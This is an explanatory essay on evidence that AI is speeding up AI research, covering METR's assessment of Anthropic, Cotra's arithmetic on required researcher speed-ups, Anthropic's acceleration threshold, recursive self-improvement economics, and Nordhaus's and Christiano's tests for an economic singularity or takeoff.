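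The method needs tasks that the best models still fail, and people must first do those tasks to establish how long they take. This becomes slow and expensive once a task takes a person days or weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If the measurements fail just as progress speeds up, a break in the trend could be hard to see.

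### A second change of pace at Anthropic

The 2024 break that Epoch identified applies to the field as a whole. There is evidence of another change about eighteen months later at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

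METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Estimate of the pace since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Statistical range (95%) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
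| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, so it may overstate improvement on messier work.

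The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did release, was far ahead of the old trend. Going by the title of a forum post about it, *Over eight months of progress in two*, the model was a little over six months ahead of schedule, since two of those months would have passed anyway. That is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. It argues that the newer internal models rule this out, because their scores keep rising on the steeper line.

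It would take more than one year of data to show whether the pace rose once or is still rising, as it would at the start of an explosion. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. Progress would total 28.5 points in a year if the pace held steady at 1.9 times the old one, or if it rose evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one. The two paths would be furthest apart halfway through the year, by about 3.4 points. That gap is smaller than the range of uncertainty for one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which runs from about 2.5 points below the model's score to 4.4 points above it.

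### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

People, rather than AI, probably caused the acceleration in AI progress in 2024. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. People developed these methods and chose to spend more on them. AI progress therefore broke from its earlier trend even though people were still largely responsible for it. Anthropic likewise credited human research for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview.

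METR thinks this had changed at Anthropic by October 2026. It judged that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80 per cent, though it called this figure a guess. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that pace by about 60 per cent. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible for the acceleration.

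Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for this judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company.

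Staff at AI companies report larger effects than outsiders find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. Redwood took the claim to mean that AI helped as much as letting every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

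In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated the gain at about twelvefold by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

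### What a doubling would require of researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She treats an AI system's ability as the product of training compute and software quality. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in progress has to come entirely from software.

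If training compute grew at rate *c* and software quality at rate *s* before the acceleration, the total rate of progress was *c* + *s*. For that rate to double while *c* stays the same, software must grow at 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, or *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate.

Software research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with the pace of research rising with the square root of each. Under this assumption, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make research three times as fast with the same computing power.

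| Growth from compute relative to software (*c*/*s*) | Speed-up needed in software | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |

Cotra first estimates a range of about four to nine, then raises her estimate to around ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is limited evidence for either number, because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and both could be wrong in the same direction.

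Her formula has an elasticity of 1, which means that more thinking can always overcome a bottleneck in experiments. With equal weights and the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier example of thinking and laboratory work, even unlimited thinking could only double the pace of software research. That would double overall progress only if compute had contributed nothing before. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either experiments hold AI research back less than that example suggests, or Anthropic's researchers also had more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about compute concerns training, so it doesn't rule out the second possibility.

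### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, which makes the threshold harder to meet than if the baseline were an average year.

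In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold and was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

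On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In its filing, it based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Relying on forecasts makes sense for a safety policy, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But forecasts are weaker evidence that a break has occurred than measurements are, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts it used.

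### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others use the term only for AI research done without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The economists instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

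They consider several ways the acceleration might end early. Developers might run short of data or of computing power for experiments, or AI's gains might be limited to particular algorithms or to skills that are useful only in AI research. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain quantity in their model is how much faster people and machines find better algorithms when AI becomes more capable. They call their estimates of such quantities "very loose" and a first draft.

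*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives a condition for AI research that could continue without people. Each generation of AI must improve the next by more than the previous generation managed, with gains counted in doublings of task length rather than in hours. A time horizon that grows from 10 hours to 20 and then to 40 adds more hours each time, but it doesn't meet the condition because each gain is a single doubling.

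According to the same essay, AI will probably do best at work where it can try many ideas cheaply, such as improving the prompts and tools around a finished model. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder to improve. Full-scale tests are expensive and slow, so choosing what to try may need deep human thought. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this division. AI there mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

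Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR measured, because feedback could double the pace temporarily even if it were too weak to sustain an acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

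### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what an approaching singularity should look like in economic statistics. He defines the singularity as a point after which better computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. He concludes that whether this happens depends on how easily information can replace other inputs.

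Suppose computing becomes a hundred times cheaper compared with everything else. People will use more of it, but whether they spend more on it depends on the elasticity of substitution. The ratio of spending on computing to other spending changes by a factor of

(relative price)^(1 − elasticity)

At an elasticity of 0.5, this ratio falls to a tenth of its former level. Computing becomes a cheap and minor part of the economy, as in Baumol's account, and the rest of the economy determines overall growth. At 1.25, the ratio roughly triples. The fastest-improving part of the economy keeps taking a larger share until it dominates, and overall growth rises towards that part's rate.

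Nordhaus looked for signs of the second case. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on his paper, lists six tests. Productivity growth should speed up, and the share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers should approach 100 per cent. Capital should become very cheap, and the total amount of it should grow faster than output. Information technology should make up a growing share of that capital, and wages should rise faster.

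Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity failed. Productivity and wages were growing more slowly, and outside computing the price of capital was falling only gradually. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that either would take about a century or more to become dominant. Nordhaus inferred that a singularity was not near, which according to the post means not before 2100.

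These results describe the economy before language models, and the tests could miss a singularity that is still approaching. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the capital share stays far from 100 per cent until machines take over the last essential tasks, and in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth looks ordinary for decades before it accelerates. A negative result on Nordhaus's tests is therefore good evidence that an economic singularity has not begun, but weaker evidence about how soon one could begin.

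### Why AI is still hard to see in world output

World output grew by a little over 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, a rate that doubles output in about 22 years. Roodman's and Hanson's models had both led people to expect faster growth by now. American labour productivity rose by about 3 per cent in 2024, according to official figures. That was well above its average in the 2010s but no faster than in several years around 2000, before large language models existed.

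AI was too small to make much difference to these totals. Companies' spending on AI chips had grown roughly sixteen-fold in three years, but at the end of 2025 it was still only about 0.2 per cent of world output, and the increase had added less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. If spending kept growing at the same rate, about two and a half times a year, it would pass 3 per cent of today's world output in another three years. An industry can thus go from almost invisible to very large in a few years at a constant growth rate.

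The revenue of AI companies has grown at least as dramatically. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The post notes that much of this apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

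If a company with nine-tenths of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with the other tenth grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Once the faster company dominates, combined growth levels off at about tenfold a year, so continued acceleration would need some other cause.

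Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but it doesn't measure how much more the customers produce. A firm might pay for an AI system but gain little until it reorganises its work, a lag that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But output statistics miss some benefits, such as free advice that doesn't replace anything people used to buy.

### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay, Christiano proposed a test of how abruptly AI would change the economy. He asked whether world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. He expected it would, and called this a slow takeoff. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

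The test distinguishes gradual acceleration from abrupt acceleration, even though both could reach the same growth rate. On Roodman's curve, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last, so an economy that doubled in four years would be doubling in about one year three or four doublings later. An economy that switched within months from ordinary growth to doubling every month would never have a four-year doubling first. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is merely fast.

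Current growth is far below either speed, so the test has not yet given an answer, and it may give one too late to be useful. A developer's AI systems could improve enormously while new factories were still under construction, with little effect on world output. AI could also do serious harm before growth reached either speed, as Jones's example of a superhuman programmer and the financial system suggests. The test does measure well how much warning the economy as a whole would get.

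### How company leaders describe the present

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the singularity as a gradual process in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". He also called AI's contribution to AI research an early form of self-improvement, and thought that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year. Like Kurzweil, he describes a smooth trend whose cause changes. The visual effect he describes is no better than Kurzweil's "knee" at showing whether the present is special.

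Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more weight on the danger of speed. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised that after training a model that advanced the frontier, the company would wait fourteen days before using it to make later models more capable. He wanted Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, "but it may be capable of it in the near ...".

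Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when its safety work is complete. The essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but that rise is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

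Both men run companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful, so their descriptions are weaker evidence than test scores that outsiders can reproduce. Amodei's promises are better evidence of who is in charge. A fourteen-day wait would achieve little if AI did not help build its successors, and it can work only while people at the company can still decide when research stops and starts.
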